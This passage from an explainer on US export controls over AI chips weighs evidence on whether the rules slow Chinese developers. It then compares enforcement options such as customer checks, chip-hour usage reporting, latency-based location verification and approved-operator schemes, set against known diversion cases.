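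The test scores fit both explanations. They also fit a third, distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing this on a large scale, and China's foreign ministry rejected his criticism in general terms. Distillation takes far less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch, so a small gap between models is compatible with a large gap in chips.

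Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without the controls. They might have been ahead, or little different. Test scores also compare the best models that companies have released and don't measure how many people a company can serve. A developer can train an excellent model and still have to ration access to it, as DeepSeek's users reportedly found.

Changes in the supply of computing power would be better evidence of whether the rule works. If it does, Chinese companies should pay more to rent chips, release large models less often or put tighter limits on users. Garcia Herrero suggests watching rental prices, Malaysia's server imports, license approvals for Chinese tenants and whether American cloud companies take over the space those tenants leave. Even these signs can mislead, since rental prices also rise when demand for AI grows.

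IST raises the more basic problem that the US has never said what the controls should ultimately achieve or how to measure their success. A rule that delays Chinese developers by a year succeeds if the aim is to gain time, but not if it is to keep them permanently behind.

### Other ways to control access

A broad license rule makes BIS decide many low-risk cases. Other designs would rely more on companies or on the chips themselves.

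**Customer checks** would require the chips' owner to identify each customer and its ultimate parent before renting chips to it. The main weakness is that a customer can conceal its identity by renting through another company. The Beijing developer whose engineers carried hard drives to Malaysia had rented first through a Singapore subsidiary and then through a Malaysian company, so checking only the name on the contract would have missed it. Checks also cost providers money, and Tan thinks this could lead some foreign data centers to prefer Chinese chips.

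Under usage reporting, the owner would report customers whose use passes a set amount. That amount could be measured in chip-hours, which the November rule doesn't count. A customer that rents 800 H100s for a weekend uses about 38,000 chip-hours, while one that runs them for a year uses 7 million. Only the second could train a large model. But a customer can divide its work among several providers, and an owner that rents out whole servers may see how heavily the chips are used without knowing what they are used for.

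**Location verification** would show roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a coded message from a trusted server. Signals in fiber-optic cable travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 500 kilometers away. A round trip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. ABC News reports that one of the Senate proposals would ask the Commerce Department to track AI chips. But a chip's location doesn't reveal its user, so every rack that ByteDance rents in Johor would pass the test.

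Under an approved-operator scheme, the US would inspect a company once, then let it import chips without further licenses as long as it met conditions on security and customers. The AI Diffusion Rule included such a scheme, which limited an approved American company to placing 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. The approach depends on inspectors noticing when an approved company is no longer trustworthy, and it favors large companies that can handle the paperwork. The exemption for American companies in the November rule is a cruder version, because it depends on where a company is headquartered rather than how well it controls its chips.

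These tools catch different things, as three known cases show:

| Tool | INF Tech's open rental in Jakarta | Beijing developer behind a Malaysian company | Servers that Company-1 allegedly sent to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Would identify the user | Only if the owner traced the real customer | Would miss them if the buyer lied |
| Usage reporting | Would show heavy use | Would show heavy use but perhaps not the user | No help |
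| Location verification | No help | No help | Would reveal that they had moved or gone silent |
| Approved operators | Depends on the conditions | Depends on inspections | Company-1 might never have won approval |

Location verification would have been especially useful against Company-1, because a replica server can't respond to a coded message. It could also replace much of the five-country license requirement, whose stated purpose is to prevent diversion. A hospital in Bangkok could then buy servers without waiting for a BIS license, provided the chips kept reporting from Bangkok. But older chips might lack the feature, and a smuggler might find a way to defeat it.

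For rentals, customer checks and usage reports work best together, since the checks identify the customer and the reports show whether its use is large enough to matter. Tan suggests auditing customers who pass a computing threshold and reviewing only clusters big enough to train frontier models. If BIS raised its threshold to 100 million TPP, for example, INF Tech's cluster would fall below it, while Tencent's in Japan would still be more than five times the limit and ByteDance's planned cluster 13 times. BIS would lose control over many small rentals but could examine the large ones properly. That may be a good trade, since congressional auditors have found that BIS already struggles to police hardware shipments.
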